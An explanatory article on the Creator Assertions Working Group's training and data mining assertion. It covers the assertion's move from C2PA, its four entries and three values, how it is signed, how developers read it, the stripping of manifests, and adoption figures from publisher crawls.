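# The Creator Assertions Working Group's training and data mining assertion

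## What the assertion is and how it moved from C2PA to CAWG

The training and data mining assertion (from here on, the training assertion) is a short machine-readable statement that lets creators record, inside a file, whether they allow it to be used for data mining, AI inference, AI training and generative AI training. Each use has its own entry, which takes the value allowed, notAllowed or constrained. For example, a photographer who wants search engines to analyse her picture so that buyers can find her, but doesn't want anyone to train an image generator on it, would set data mining to allowed and generative AI training to notAllowed.

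The training and data mining assertion began in the technical specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which defines statements that creators can attach to their files, now maintains it. The move changed the assertion's labels and left confusion about its name, and that confusion later appeared in a European Union survey.

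### How Content Credentials carry the statement

The training assertion is part of Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) compares Content Credentials to a nutrition label that shows if it has been tampered with.

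C2PA's *Content Credentials*, version 2.0 of the specification, uses a photograph as its worked example. When the photographer takes a picture, a camera that supports the standard writes several assertions, which are labelled statements about the file, such as the make of the camera or a thumbnail of the picture. One assertion holds a cryptographic hash, a short string that the camera computes from the image data. If anyone alters the data, computing the hash again gives a different string. The camera lists the assertions in a claim and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG. If the photographer then crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest and keeps the first. The training assertion is another labelled statement in a manifest.

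The signature comes with an X.509 certificate, an electronic document that ties a signing key to a named holder. A valid signature is evidence of which product made the manifest, and it shows that nobody has changed the claim since. The assertions and the image have to match as well. If someone changed notAllowed to allowed in the harbour picture, the check would fail.

C2PA's guiding principles limit validation to checking that the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and have not been tampered with, so validation doesn't establish whether the statement is true. The World Privacy Forum also notes that C2PA is not built to fact-check the information in a piece of content. This is a problem for permissions, because a stranger could copy the harbour picture, strip out its manifest and use a signing tool to write a new one that allows every use. The new signature would be valid,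 and it would show which tool he used but not who owns the picture.

The claim signature also does not name the photographer. Perry and Scouten describe two signatures from two responsible parties. The hardware or software product signs the claim. A person or organisation that wants to vouch for the content can add an optional CAWG identity assertion, which carries the second signature.

### Signals on the file and signals on the address

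The training assertion is an asset-based signal, which is a statement of permission attached to the file. A location-based signal is attached to a website or address. A familiar example is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit.

Michael Steidl and David Riecks lead the photo metadata working group at the IPTC, the news industry's standards body. *The IPTC Photo Metadata (PMD) and data mining* (Steidl and Riecks, 2023) traces the usual route of a photograph from its maker to agencies, then to publishers, then to viewers. Each stop may be a different website with a different owner. The photographer controls robots.txt only on her own site, but a statement inside the file can stay with the photograph along the whole route.

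The assertion can also be lost, because a file can become separated from its manifest when its metadata is removed or corrupted. C2PA acknowledged this as early as version 1.3 and suggested searching a database for a matching copy with the manifest intact. A crawler can read robots.txt before it collects anything, but it has to fetch at least part of a picture before it can find an embedded manifest. A photographer who publishes on her own site therefore has good reason to use both robots.txt and the assertion.

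### From C2PA 1.3 to CAWG 1.1

C2PA released version 1.0 of its specification in December 2021. Version 1.2, released in October 2022, still had no training and data mining entry among its standard assertions. C2PA added one in version 1.3, in April 2023, under the label c2pa.training-mining. It placed the entry last among the standard assertions and left it out of both the summary table and the list of changes for that version.

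On 4 May 2023 Steidl and Riecks presented a draft data mining property for photographs and matched some of its values to the new C2PA labels. One value, which fits the harbour photographer's position, allowed data mining except for training generative AI. They considered search engines' use of web content accepted or even liked, but thought it should be possible to prohibit mining for commercial business.

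C2PA kept the assertion in version 1.4 of its specification, in November 2023, but removed it in version 2.0, in January 2024. The version history for 2.0 describes "a significant departure from previous versions": only hardware or software could now be an actor, not humans or organisations. In version 1.3, C2PA had expected some actors to be human and to add information such as copyright. C2PA listed the removal of the training assertion as one result of the "philosophical change", along with the removal of identified humans from assertion metadata and of an assertion for endorsements. However, the glossary of version 2.0 still defines an actor as "a human or non-human".

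Book publishers noticed the gap within weeks. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was developing TDMRep, a competing way to state an opt-out from text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data for patterns. On 22 February 2024 one of its participants, Giulia Marangoni of the Italian publishers' association, asked on the group's mailing list how C2PA now expressed an opt-out. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, who credited the group's work with helping him design the C2PA solution, replied four days later. He argued that one technology should serve all media types, but did not answer her question. Laurent Le Meur of EDRLab, a digital publishing laboratory, asked him again on 1 March. He warned that a missing or hard-to-find opt-out section could make people think C2PA had no interest in opt-outs after all.

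Rosenthol (2024) replied the same day that the assertion had moved to a new group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership, and that "Everything remains the same technically".

The new group was the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which had started work early that year. In its scope document, the group said it would re-publish the assertion that C2PA had removed. Rosenthol's message linked to a draft of version 1.0. Le Meur (2024) noted on 5 March that it was only a draft, and that Eric Scouten, also of Adobe, led the group. CAWG must have published version 1.0 by 22 July 2024, because on that date it published a draft of version 1.1 and referred implementers to 1.0 in the meantime.

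Rosenthol's assurance holds for the assertion's structure but not for its labels. The move kept the four uses, the three values, and the rule that constrained counts as notAllowed when no further information is available. But c2pa.training-mining became cawg.training-mining, and the labels of the four entries changed in the same way. A program that searches for the old label will not find the new one until someone updates the code.

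The labels changed because only labels that C2PA defines can begin with c2pa., and other bodies have to use their own prefix. According to a notice to implementers in the July draft of the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), the specification "is not a product of the C2PA itself" and so cannot use the C2PA prefix.

The draft also differs from C2PA 1.3 in a couple of phrases. C2PA had described generative training as training a model that could "produce derivative assets". CAWG changed this to "generate assets" without giving a reason, though "derivative" has particular implications in copyright law. CAWG also described the assertion as provided by "a human actor", a kind of actor that C2PA had just removed from its own specification.

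CAWG expected to release version 1.1 of the training assertion late in 2024. In March 2025, before the release, CAWG became a working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a membership body that develops standards for digital identity. DIF's *DIF Newsletter #49* (2025) named Scouten as chair and gave 10 March as the start of meetings. DIF's *Welcoming Creator Assertions Working Group to DIF* explained that the arrangement also brought in members of the Trust Over IP Foundation. CAWG approved version 1.1 on 6 May 2025, and ratification followed on 16 May.

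Version 1.1 appears to be the latest. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's registry of specifications lists it as such, but the registry is weak evidence because it also lists 1.1 as the latest version of CAWG's identity assertion, which has a newer version. The group's own plans are better evidence, since in November 2025 Perry and Scouten announced new versions of the identity and metadata assertions but none of the training assertion.

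"Version 1.3" can mean either C2PA's specification of April 2023, which introduced c2pa.training-mining, or a later CAWG release. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026) reported in August 2026 that CAWG had approved "CAWG Specifications version 1.3". It described changes to fields for expected countersigners and to the validation of identity certificates, but did not mention the training assertion. More changes may come, since the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Creator Assertions Working Group* page now lists a Consent Task Force that meets every two weeks.

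### Why C2PA leaves permissions out, and why its name sticks

C2PA has given little explanation for keeping such statements out of its specification. The only reasons on record are the restriction of actors to hardware and software, listed in the version history of 2.0, and a later remark that these technologies are "not in scope".

The assertion probably moved because a camera or an editing program can verify what it did to a file but not what the file's owner permits. That fits the way Perry and Scouten divide the work, with C2PA covering "what and how" and CAWG covering "who". But it doesn't fully explain the move, because version 2.0 also began to separate assertions that the signer creates from those it only gathers, and C2PA could presumably have kept a photographer's permission as a gathered assertion. Instead, C2PA left the job to third parties. Its specification lets outside bodies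 define their own assertions, so a CAWG statement can still appear in a C2PA manifest.

The "not in scope" remark comes from a notice of 22 January 2026. The European Union had run a consultation on opt-outs, and its survey referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions". C2PA (2026) replied that its specification contains no standard assertion for text and data mining or digital rights management, but that third parties can extend the specification to meet needs the core does not address.

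C2PA's notice is correct about the specification since version 2.0, but it doesn't mention that C2PA itself defined such an assertion in versions 1.3 and 1.4, or that CAWG now maintains it. Someone who read only the notice could easily conclude that the survey had asked about something that does not exist. The IPTC's answers to common questions are more helpful because they list the "CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion" among the opt-out solutions that the European Commission is assessing.

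The C2PA name is now wrong, but it was correct from April 2023 to January 2024. Files signed in those months may still carry the c2pa. labels, because C2PA designed manifests so that they could be validated indefinitely. Documentation also kept the old name in use. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials and publishes open-source tools for them, taught developers the old labels and sent them to the C2PA specification for details. Its newer guidance, *Writing assertions and actions*, says that CAWG's assertions have replaced the old ones.

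The training assertion can still be mistaken for one of C2PA's own. *Marking your photos as not to be used for AI training* (2025), a feature request on Adobe's user forum, asked the company in August to support the "c2pa 'Do Not Train' assertions", nineteen months after C2PA had dropped them. Its author had found them in the Initiative's documentation. Even in a correctly labelled file, the training assertion appears inside a C2PA manifest next to C2PA's own assertions, and only a four-letter prefix shows that it comes from another group.

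## How to write the assertion: four uses, three values and a signature

To add a training assertion to her harbour picture, a photographer has to decide which uses to mention and what to permit for each. Software then writes her answers into a manifest and signs it. Choosing the uses takes the most care, because it is hard to tell from an entry's name what it covers.

### Choosing the uses

The Creator Assertions Working Group defines four entries in its July 2024 draft of version 1.1:

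- `cawg.data_mining` covers extracting text or data from the file to find "patterns, trends, and correlations". This includes text inside a picture. A researcher who used character recognition to read boat names in thousands of harbour photographs, and then counted which boats turned up where, would be mining them.
- `cawg.ai_inference` covers giving the file to a trained model to get a result, such as a caption for the harbour picture.
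- `cawg.ai_training` covers training models that don't generate anything, such as a detector that finds boats in photographs.
- `cawg.ai_generative_training` covers training models that could generate new files, such as an image generator.

CAWG distinguishes the two kinds of training because generative training makes it possible to create new files from the training files, while training an object detector does not. A photographer might be glad to have her pictures used to train a boat detector for the coastguard but object to their use in training a generator whose harbour pictures compete with hers.

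The name `cawg.ai_training` is misleading because it sounds as if it covers all training. A creator who sets only that entry to notAllowed has not opted out of training for image generators. The Content Authenticity Initiative notes that people sometimes call the generative entry the "do not train" assertion, and that entry is closer to what most creators have in mind.

CAWG did not split inference in the same way. A search engine that runs a classifier over the harbour picture to file it under "boats" is using it for inference, and so is a stranger who uploads it to an image generator to copy its style. The photographer wants the classification but not the copying, but one entry covers both. Search indexing has no entry of its own either, and data mining is the nearest fit.

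The entries also overlap. Training is a way of extracting patterns, so a developer could argue that permission for data mining covers training. The draft has no rule for choosing between two entries that both apply. The natural reading is that the more specific entry takes precedence, but that only helps a creator who has filled it in, so anyone who allows data mining should also write both training entries.

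A toolmaker can add custom entries for other uses. Each entry's label must follow C2PA's syntax for custom labels, which starts with a reversed domain name, as in `com.harbourphotos.search_indexing`. CAWG reserves labels that begin with `cawg.` for its own future versions. Its schema (the formal description of the data) accepts any value in a custom entry, so another company's crawler will probably ignore the entry unless the two companies have agreed on what it means.

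### Choosing the values

A creator uses allowed to give permission, notAllowed to refuse it, and constrained to give it only on some condition. For constrained, the Creator Assertions Working Group suggests that anyone interested contact the rights holder, author or signer. Without further information, constrained counts as notAllowed, which is sensible because developers who don't know the condition can't tell whether they have met it.

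The creator can explain the condition in a text field. CAWG suggests giving the name of a well-known licence (such as a Creative Commons licence), the address of a policy file, or free text. A licence name is the easiest to process, since a developer can keep a list of the licences it accepts. An address can point to fuller terms, which the creator can update without signing the work again, but a developer who relied on earlier terms may have trouble proving what they were.

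Free text can include conditions that a program can't interpret. In CAWG's example, a file "may only be mined on days whose names end in 'y'". In English that is every day, but a simple crawler could not work out that the condition is always met. The draft covers missing information but not conditions like this. A cautious developer would treat them as notAllowed too.

All four entries are optional in the schema, and the draft sets no default for a missing one. A missing entry therefore neither permits nor refuses anything, so a creator who wants to refuse a use has to write notAllowed.

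### Writing the data

The harbour photographer allows data mining, refuses generative training and offers a licence for other training. She leaves inference out, because she can't separate the search engine's classifier from the style copier. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, her assertion looks like this:

```json
{
  "label": "cawg.training-mining",
  "data": {
    "entries": {
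      "cawg.data_mining": { "use": "allowed" },
      "cawg.ai_training": {
        "use": "constrained",
        "constraint_info": "Licence terms: harbourphotos.example/ai-licence"
      },
      "cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" }
    }
  }
}
```

The label identifies the training assertion, and everything under `data` is its content. A toolmaker puts this block into the manifest's list of assertions, next to the ones about edits and thumbnails.

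Published examples differ in their use of the `entries` wrapper, which can confuse toolmakers who work from them. The July 2024 draft puts the four entries directly into the assertion. The Content Authenticity Initiative puts them inside an object called `entries`, as above. IPTC's *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practice Recommendations* (2025), published twelve days after version 1.1 was ratified, includes the word `entries` but omits the pair of braces that should follow it, so pasting its example into a program will cause an error. The Initiative's form is the safest to copy because it is well-formed and comes with open-source tools that many developers use.

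The draft also spells the field for conditions inconsistently, as `constraints_info` in its explanatory text and `constraint_info` in its schema and example. The Initiative's documentation has the same mismatch between text and example. Toolmakers should use the schema's spelling, because software that doesn't find `constraint_info` has to treat constrained as notAllowed. With the extra "s", such software would treat the photographer's licence offer as a refusal.

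### Signing it, and putting a name to it

Although the software signs the manifest, its maker does not necessarily vouch for the photographer's answers. Newer C2PA manifests divide assertions into created and gathered ones. The signer is responsible for created assertions, such as a program's record that it cropped the picture, but not for gathered assertions, which come from elsewhere in the workflow.

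Information that a person enters counts as gathered, and the Content Authenticity Initiative gives `cawg.training-mining` as a common example. Its toolkit treats every assertion as gathered by default, except the hash that binds the manifest to the file, so a toolmaker only has to leave the training assertion off the list of created ones.

A gathered training assertion on its own is an anonymous request. To attach her name to it, the photographer needs a CAWG identity assertion, whose signature covers a list of other assertions in the manifest. The toolmaker has to include the training assertion in that list, or her signature will cover the picture but not her permissions.

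World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes the evidence that can support such a name. It includes driving licences and other government documents, professional credentials, social media accounts and digital wallets. The name in the assertion has to match the name in the source. CAWG also requires systems to prevent anyone from moving an identity assertion from one file to another. Otherwise a stranger could attach the photographer's identity to a picture she had never seen. The review also notes that some creators don't want to be identified. They can leave out the identity assertion and keep the training assertion.

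There are two ways to make an identity assertion. An organisation such as a news agency can sign with its own X.509 certificate. An individual can use an identity claims aggregator, a third party that checks her accounts or documents and signs a credential for her. DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* describes the aggregator as an external authority that translates a long-lived identifier into ones that are meaningful wherever someone uses the file.

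The Content Authenticity Initiative supports reading by both routes, but its toolkit can sign only with a certificate. A freelance photographer who wants the aggregator route therefore needs a service that offers it, and has reason to check who trusts that service. The Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create certain kinds of identifier and sign with them, so the Initiative's library treats every aggregator as untrusted unless it is on an explicit list of approved ones.

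### Developer tools or Adobe's app

The open-source toolkit gives access to all four entries, all three values and the text field, but it is for people who write software. Others can use Adobe's Content Authenticity app, a free web app that was still in beta in September 2025. Users can apply credentials only on a desktop computer, and can sign as many as 50 files at a time.

The app replaces the grid of entries and values with one checkbox: "I request that generative AI models not train on or use my content." Adobe Design's *Behind the design* shows the setting tagged "experimental". To tick the box, a creator must include a verified name or at least one linked social media account. LinkedIn's verification service can confirm the name. Linking an account proves that the creator controls it without revealing her legal name. Each request therefore comes with some form of identity, though the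 toolkit leaves the decision to require one to the toolmaker.

The checkbox combines two uses that CAWG lists separately. According to Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference*, it covers both training and using a picture to create new content, as with Firefly's Style Reference tool. The nearest equivalent in the training assertion would be notAllowed for generative training and for inference. But CAWG's inference entry covers every kind of trained model, not only the generative ones covered by Adobe's request. If the app writes notAllowed for inference, it records a broader refusal than the creator agreed to, one that would also cover a search engine's classifier.

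Adobe's documentation does not name the label or the entries that the app writes. To find them, a creator can sign a test picture and read its manifest with the open-source tools.

The harbour photographer can't state her full position in the app, because it has no setting for data mining or non-generative training and no way to offer a licence. Adobe also won't accept a file on Adobe Stock, its picture marketplace, if the box is ticked. A photographer who wants to sell there has to leave the box unticked or keep separate copies, with and without the request.

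Some of Adobe's customers want finer control. *Marking your photos as not to be used for AI training* suggests putting the separate assertions in the export dialog of Lightroom, Adobe's photo software. In October 2025 another user asked in the same discussion whether the assertions were technically enforceable or merely symbolic.

### What to use alongside it

Photographers could already state permissions inside a file before CAWG existed. The PLUS Coalition, which develops licensing standards for pictures, defined a metadata property called Data Mining. IPTC adopted it for photographs in version 2023.1 of its Photo Metadata Standard and later for video. Software stores the property in the file's XMP metadata, which IPTC says all major image editors support. The property is unsigned, so anyone can change it without leaving a trace.

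The property takes one value for the whole file, from a fixed list. These are the four values that IPTC picks out, with their nearest equivalents in the training assertion:

| Data Mining property | Nearest training assertion | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | allowed for data mining and both kinds of training | The value's name leaves inference unclear |
| Prohibited | notAllowed for data mining and both kinds of training | The value's name leaves inference unclear |
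| Prohibited for generative AI/ML training | notAllowed for generative training | The creator can't add a separate condition for other training |
| Prohibited except for search engine indexing | notAllowed for both kinds of training, constrained for data mining with an explanation | CAWG has no entry for search indexing |

*Content ARCs* (2025), a proposal for clearing rights to training data, describes the property as a catch-all opt-out from any form of AI use, which is true of the value Prohibited but not of the narrower value for generative training. The narrower value is the best match for the harbour picture, but it leaves out her licence offer. A developer who read only the XMP data might also conclude that she had no conditions for training a boat detector.

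In its instructions for copying IPTC metadata into a manifest, the Content Authenticity Initiative tells developers not to use the property for these permissions and to write the training assertion instead. IPTC recommends using both and notes that they can exist in the same file, but it is talking about the XMP data outside the manifest. A photographer can follow both recommendations by keeping the property in the XMP data and the training assertion in the manifest. She should write the property before she signs, because the hash normally covers the XMP data and a later change would make the check fail.

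IPTC's guidance of May 2025 lists twelve opt-out techniques. Besides the property and the assertion, they include a visible notice, robots.txt, firewalls, and several versions of TDMRep, the W3C group's protocol. IPTC published version 2.0 in March 2026, as CEPIC's *IPTC Publishes v2.0 of AI opt-out guidelines* (2026) reported, and added two protocols from late 2025. These are probably RSL and Content Signals, since IPTC then warns that these proprietary technologies could become de facto standards if no formal one appears.

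The guidance is for publishers who want to reserve everything, so it can cause problems for the harbour photographer, whose assertion allows data mining. IPTC's model wording for a copyright notice reserves both text and data mining and AI training, so pasting it into her picture's metadata would contradict the assertion. TDMRep's basic setting is a 0 or a 1 for text and data mining as a whole, and trust.txt, another file for a website, has a single yes or no for training. Using every technique at once would obscure her detailed choices with less specific ones. It would be better for her to use the assertion, the matching Data Mining value and a notice in her own words. She can then block individual AI crawlers in robots.txt, if she accepts that this also keeps them from the mining she allows.

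### Is the choice binary?

Erik Passoja, a CAWG member, complains that the training assertion offers "a binary choice (allowed / not allowed) across a narrow scope". In 2026 he proposed expanding it into a set of consent assertions for performers, photographers, musicians, writers and companies. These would record what others may do with a file, who may do it and under what conditions. Each would hold a flag or a value from a fixed list, and could point to a registry with the detailed terms.

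The first half of Passoja's claim is wrong if taken literally. There are three values, and a creator can set or omit each of the four entries separately, which gives 255 possible combinations, not counting conditions or custom entries. But Passoja has a point in practice. The third value depends on a text field with no fixed format, and without usable text it turns into notAllowed. A program that can't interpret the text can therefore use only yes and no. The address of a policy file already does some of what Passoja wants from a registry, but CAWG has not standardised the file's contents.

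He is right that the scope is narrow, because all four entries concern analysis or AI. For example, an actor can't use them to say whether an advertiser may reuse a recording of her voice.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) objects to opt-outs in general for a different reason. A creator who decides at training time must either accept all future uses of the model or miss out entirely on the potential benefits of generative AI. More values for the training entry would not fix this, because the photographer's objection may depend on what people later ask the model to make. She might accept a generator that draws harbours for a school textbook but object to one that imitates her style for a rival agency. CAWG has no entry for a model's outputs, so for now she would have to set generative training to constrained and put her conditions on outputs in the licence.

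## How to read and honour the assertion, and how often anyone does

A developer assembling a training set needs to know whether her company may use each file as planned. A crawler may have collected the file from a site that the file's creator has never visited. The Creator Assertions Working Group's July 2024 draft has one firm rule for her, to treat `constrained` as `notAllowed` when no explanation accompanies it. The draft does not require her to look for the assertion or to obey it.

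### From file to decision

A workable procedure adds C2PA's validation and some record-keeping to that rule:

1. Look for a manifest in the file as downloaded, before any resizing, which can remove it. Some formats can't hold a manifest, so check for a side-car (a separate file linked to the picture) as well.
2. Validate the manifest. Check the signature on the claim, then compute the file's hash again and compare it with the signed one.
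3. Search the assertions for `cawg.training-mining` and for the older `c2pa.training-mining`.
4. Find the entry for the planned use and read its value. For generative training this is `cawg.ai_generative_training`, or `c2pa.ai_generative_training` in an older file. If the value is constrained, read the text field too.
5. Record the decision, the planned use, the file's address and the date, with copies of the manifest and any licence terms. The file at that address may later change or lose its manifest.

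A manifest can fail the second step for very different reasons. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, which reports on a regular check of news publishers' pictures, distinguishes files changed after signing from files with an expired certificate or an issuer outside the trust list. Issuers outside the list are often legitimate.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the hash skips an "exclusion range" of the file, so a file can pass validation even if that range has changed. A developer who also reads the XMP Data Mining property should confirm that the hash covers it before treating it as signed.

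### Four buyers for one photograph

The harbour photographer allowed data mining, offered a licence for non-generative training, refused generative training and left inference out. Four buyers would get four different answers:

| Buyer | Entry | What follows from CAWG's draft | What a cautious buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search indexer | Data mining: allowed | Permission to extract text and data | Indexes the picture, after checking whether its indexing also counts as inference |
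| Object-detection team | AI training: constrained, with an address for licence terms | No unconditional permission | Reads the terms, saves a dated copy and gets a licence before training |
| Image-generator team | Generative training: notAllowed | No permission | Leaves the picture out |
| Service that feeds images to a trained model | Inference: no entry | No answer | Looks for other signals, then asks the photographer |

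The search indexer's case is less simple than it looks, because if it runs a classifier, it also has to check whether the assertion allows inference. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) describes the same difficulty at the IETF, an internet standards body. AI developers that also run search engines argued there that search now relies so heavily on AI that they couldn't include content whose owners had opted out of AI uses.

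If the object-detection team licenses the picture for a boat detector and a colleague later reuses the dataset for an image generator, the licence doesn't cover the new use. So the record needs to include the planned use as well as the file.

### Where the specification gives no answer

Because a missing entry has no default meaning, the fourth buyer can't tell whether the photographer had no objection to inference, never thought about it, or used software without that setting. The service can check robots.txt and the XMP property for a clearer statement, but whether it may go ahead without one is a legal question.

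CAWG also doesn't say what to do with an assertion in a manifest that fails validation. It makes sense to treat refusals and permissions differently. If a delivery network re-encoded the harbour picture, the hash no longer matches, but the refusal of generative training is very probably still the photographer's. A developer who respects it loses only one picture. Relying on a permission from a broken manifest is riskier, because someone may have tampered with the manifest.

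In the November 2026 crawl, all four pictures with manifests on IPTC's own website failed validation, so a developer who discarded every failing manifest would have ignored all four. The published results give only the category "other_invalid" for these failures.

An edited file can contain two conflicting manifests. Suppose a magazine crops the harbour picture, and its software adds a manifest that allows generative training. The later manifest describes the current file, but the earlier one may be the only one from the rights holder. *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, lists conflicting claims among its objections to the assertion.

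A cautious developer would follow the stricter manifest unless the same identity had signed both statements. If the magazine's manifest has no training assertion, she should still respect the photographer's refusal, since cropping a picture doesn't cancel the refusal. Collages are harder because each source picture can have its own manifest. One refusal among twenty pictures would arguably rule out the whole collage.

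A crawler that obeys a block in robots.txt never reads the assertion, so it has no conflict to resolve. The harder case is a site that allows every crawler but hosts a picture whose assertion disallows training. The site's owner may have no rights in the picture, and may not even have written the robots.txt file.

For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026 and traced their AI opt-outs to whoever had set them. Default settings of platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. A statement that a photographer put in her own file is better evidence of what she wants than a platform's or host's default, so a developer should follow the file.

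Sometimes the conflict comes only from different vocabularies. Content Signals, an extension of robots.txt that the network company Cloudflare announced in 2025, has one setting for all AI training, generative or not, as Keller notes. If a site uses it to refuse training, the refusal seems to contradict the harbour photographer's licence offer for boat detectors, and the object-detection team would have to ask her.

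### Stripped copies

All of this works only if the manifest is still in the file. A copy that has lost its manifest looks the same as a file that never had one, so the developer can't tell that there was a refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", and lists screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads as ways to lose it.

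Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight major social platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). None kept the credentials. Google, Meta and Microsoft all own large social platforms and sit on C2PA's steering committee. The test used one video, so it is only indirect evidence about photographs, and platforms may have changed since October 2025, when it was done.

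By March 2026 some platforms were at least reading the data. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* summarises a study by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models. But a platform can read a manifest on upload, show a label and then serve a copy without the manifest.

A screenshot in Digital Camera World's *New LinkedIn feature helps you prove authorship of your photographs* shows that LinkedIn can also display a creator's request that generative models not train on or use a picture. A crawler that downloads only the image doesn't get that display. Anyone can delete the whole manifest, so the article is wrong that the data "can't simply be stripped out". Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago, whose team makes tools to protect artists' work from AI training, called deleting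 metadata trivial in IT Brew's *Adobe’s Content Authenticity app offers ’nutritional label’ to hungry LLMs*.

News organisations also lose manifests, sometimes against their wishes. In Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact*, an engineer at a North American newsroom says its ingestion software removed manifests until the newsroom persuaded the vendor to fix it. The content management system then removed them before publication.

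IPTC's *About Metawatch* reports that 89.3% of the news images in its September 2026 sample had no embedded metadata. A 2018 survey by the company IMATAG found 80%, but used a different sampling method. IPTC acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a delivery network removed a picture's metadata or the publisher never embedded any.

### Recovering a lost manifest

One answer to stripping is to keep another copy of the manifest elsewhere and find it from the picture itself. *Content ARCs* describes two ways to do this. A watermark is an identifier hidden in the pixels. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from how the picture looks, without changing it. For the harbour picture, recovery would work like this:

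1. The photographer's software embeds a watermark or computes a fingerprint, then signs the manifest.
2. It stores a copy of the manifest in a registry, under the identifier from the watermark or fingerprint.
3. A social platform removes the manifest from the picture, and a crawler collects the bare copy.
4. The developer's software decodes the watermark, or computes the fingerprint again, and looks up the result in the registry.
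5. The registry returns the manifest, and the developer reads the training assertion.

If the platform re-encoded the picture, the hash in the recovered manifest won't match it. The link between the picture and the manifest then depends on how reliable the watermark or fingerprint is.

Parts of this system exist. DECORAIT, a research project, used fingerprints and a decentralised registry to look up AI opt-outs in C2PA metadata. Adobe developed a watermark, TrustMark, for the other route. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* presents that route as the solution to metadata being stripped.

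That is too optimistic for now, although watermarks look like the better of the two methods. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe using an invisible watermark to recover a securely signed manifest as promising. They reject fingerprinting for high-confidence results and warn that it is expensive at scale, which matters a great deal to a developer with billions of pictures to look up.

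A watermark is useful only to someone with the right decoder, and *Content ARCs* warns that tools are splitting into groups that work only with their own scheme. Making decoders public is also risky. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which an attacker repeatedly tests altered pictures against a decoder to learn how to defeat the watermark.

Fingerprints can match the wrong picture. ISCC, an international standard for identifying content, uses 64-bit codes for images. In a registry of *n* pictures, the probability that at least two share a code is roughly

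P ≈ 1 − e^(−n²/2^65)

which reaches 50% at about five billion pictures. *Content ARCs* uses this figure to argue that the codes are too short, but it sounds worse than it is. It is the chance of a single coincidence anywhere in the registry. The chance that the harbour picture in particular shares its code with one of five billion others is about one in four billion.

However, the formula assumes that the codes are spread evenly, whereas pictures that look similar are meant to have similar fingerprints. The more serious problem, which the paper also raises, is that ISCC's method misses small differences and so produces many false matches. Pictures taken by two photographers on the same quay might get the same code, and a developer could then apply one photographer's permission to the other's picture.

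There is also no global registry to search. *Content ARCs* considers a central one impractical and suggests connecting many registries through a single query point. Young and colleagues say that best practice for storing manifests still needs research. Until developers can search the registries together, they can learn very little from a failed lookup, because the photographer may have registered her picture somewhere they didn't search.

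### Who acts on it

Adobe's help page, last updated in September 2025, lists two supporters of the preference that creators set in its Content Authenticity app: Firefly, Adobe's own image generator, and Spawning, a company that collected opt-outs from AI training.

Firefly doesn't accept a marked picture in its Style Reference, Structure Reference or Generate Similar tools. Anyone who uploads one gets a message that its Content Credentials prevent this use, and can only cancel or choose another image.

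Adobe gives up much less by promising not to train on marked pictures. The company says it trains Firefly only on licensed content, such as pictures from Adobe Stock, and Adobe Stock already refuses marked pictures. The upload block is more meaningful because it stops Adobe's customers from doing something they want to do. The block still depends on the manifest, so a screenshot of the harbour picture would presumably get through. The help page doesn't specify whether Firefly would honour a training assertion written by another company's software.

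In October 2024 Andy Parsons of Adobe told IT Brew that Spawning had committed to recognising the preference and that Adobe was talking to other generative AI companies. Keller reports that Spawning apparently stopped operating in summer 2025, and that its Do Not Train registry and ai.txt protocol are no longer available. Adobe's page still listed Spawning that September. No other AI developer appears to have made a public commitment since, so Adobe is the only company known to act on the preference.

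### How many files carry it

Very few published pictures seem to contain the training assertion. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reports that 1 of 502 publishers used it in a 2026 crawl. That publisher was IPTC itself, with four images. The count includes assertions that allow training, so these four may not be refusals.

IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports a later snapshot in which robots.txt was much more common, with 38.1% of sites using it to block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Other newer signals were also rare: nine sites had a TDMRep file, three had ai.txt and two had an RSL licence.

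These figures come from a curated list of major news publishers. IPTC's crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each site and checks one lead image per article. Lead images are most likely to have kept an agency's metadata, so checking them should make the assertion more likely to be found. But the sample leaves out photographers' own websites and portfolio sites, where users of Adobe's app may well publish. The 502 publishers also probably include some whose pictures the crawler never fetched, because IPTC includes sites that blocked the crawler when it measures AI preferences.

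The publishers in IPTC's sample clearly use robots.txt to opt out more often than websites in general do. Across 3.4 million sites from five countries, Lawenda found AI opt-out rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia. Even the Czech rate is about a tenth of the share of IPTC's publishers that blocked GPTBot. Lawenda checked websites' files, headers and tags but didn't look inside images, and there seems to be no count of the training assertion across the wider web.

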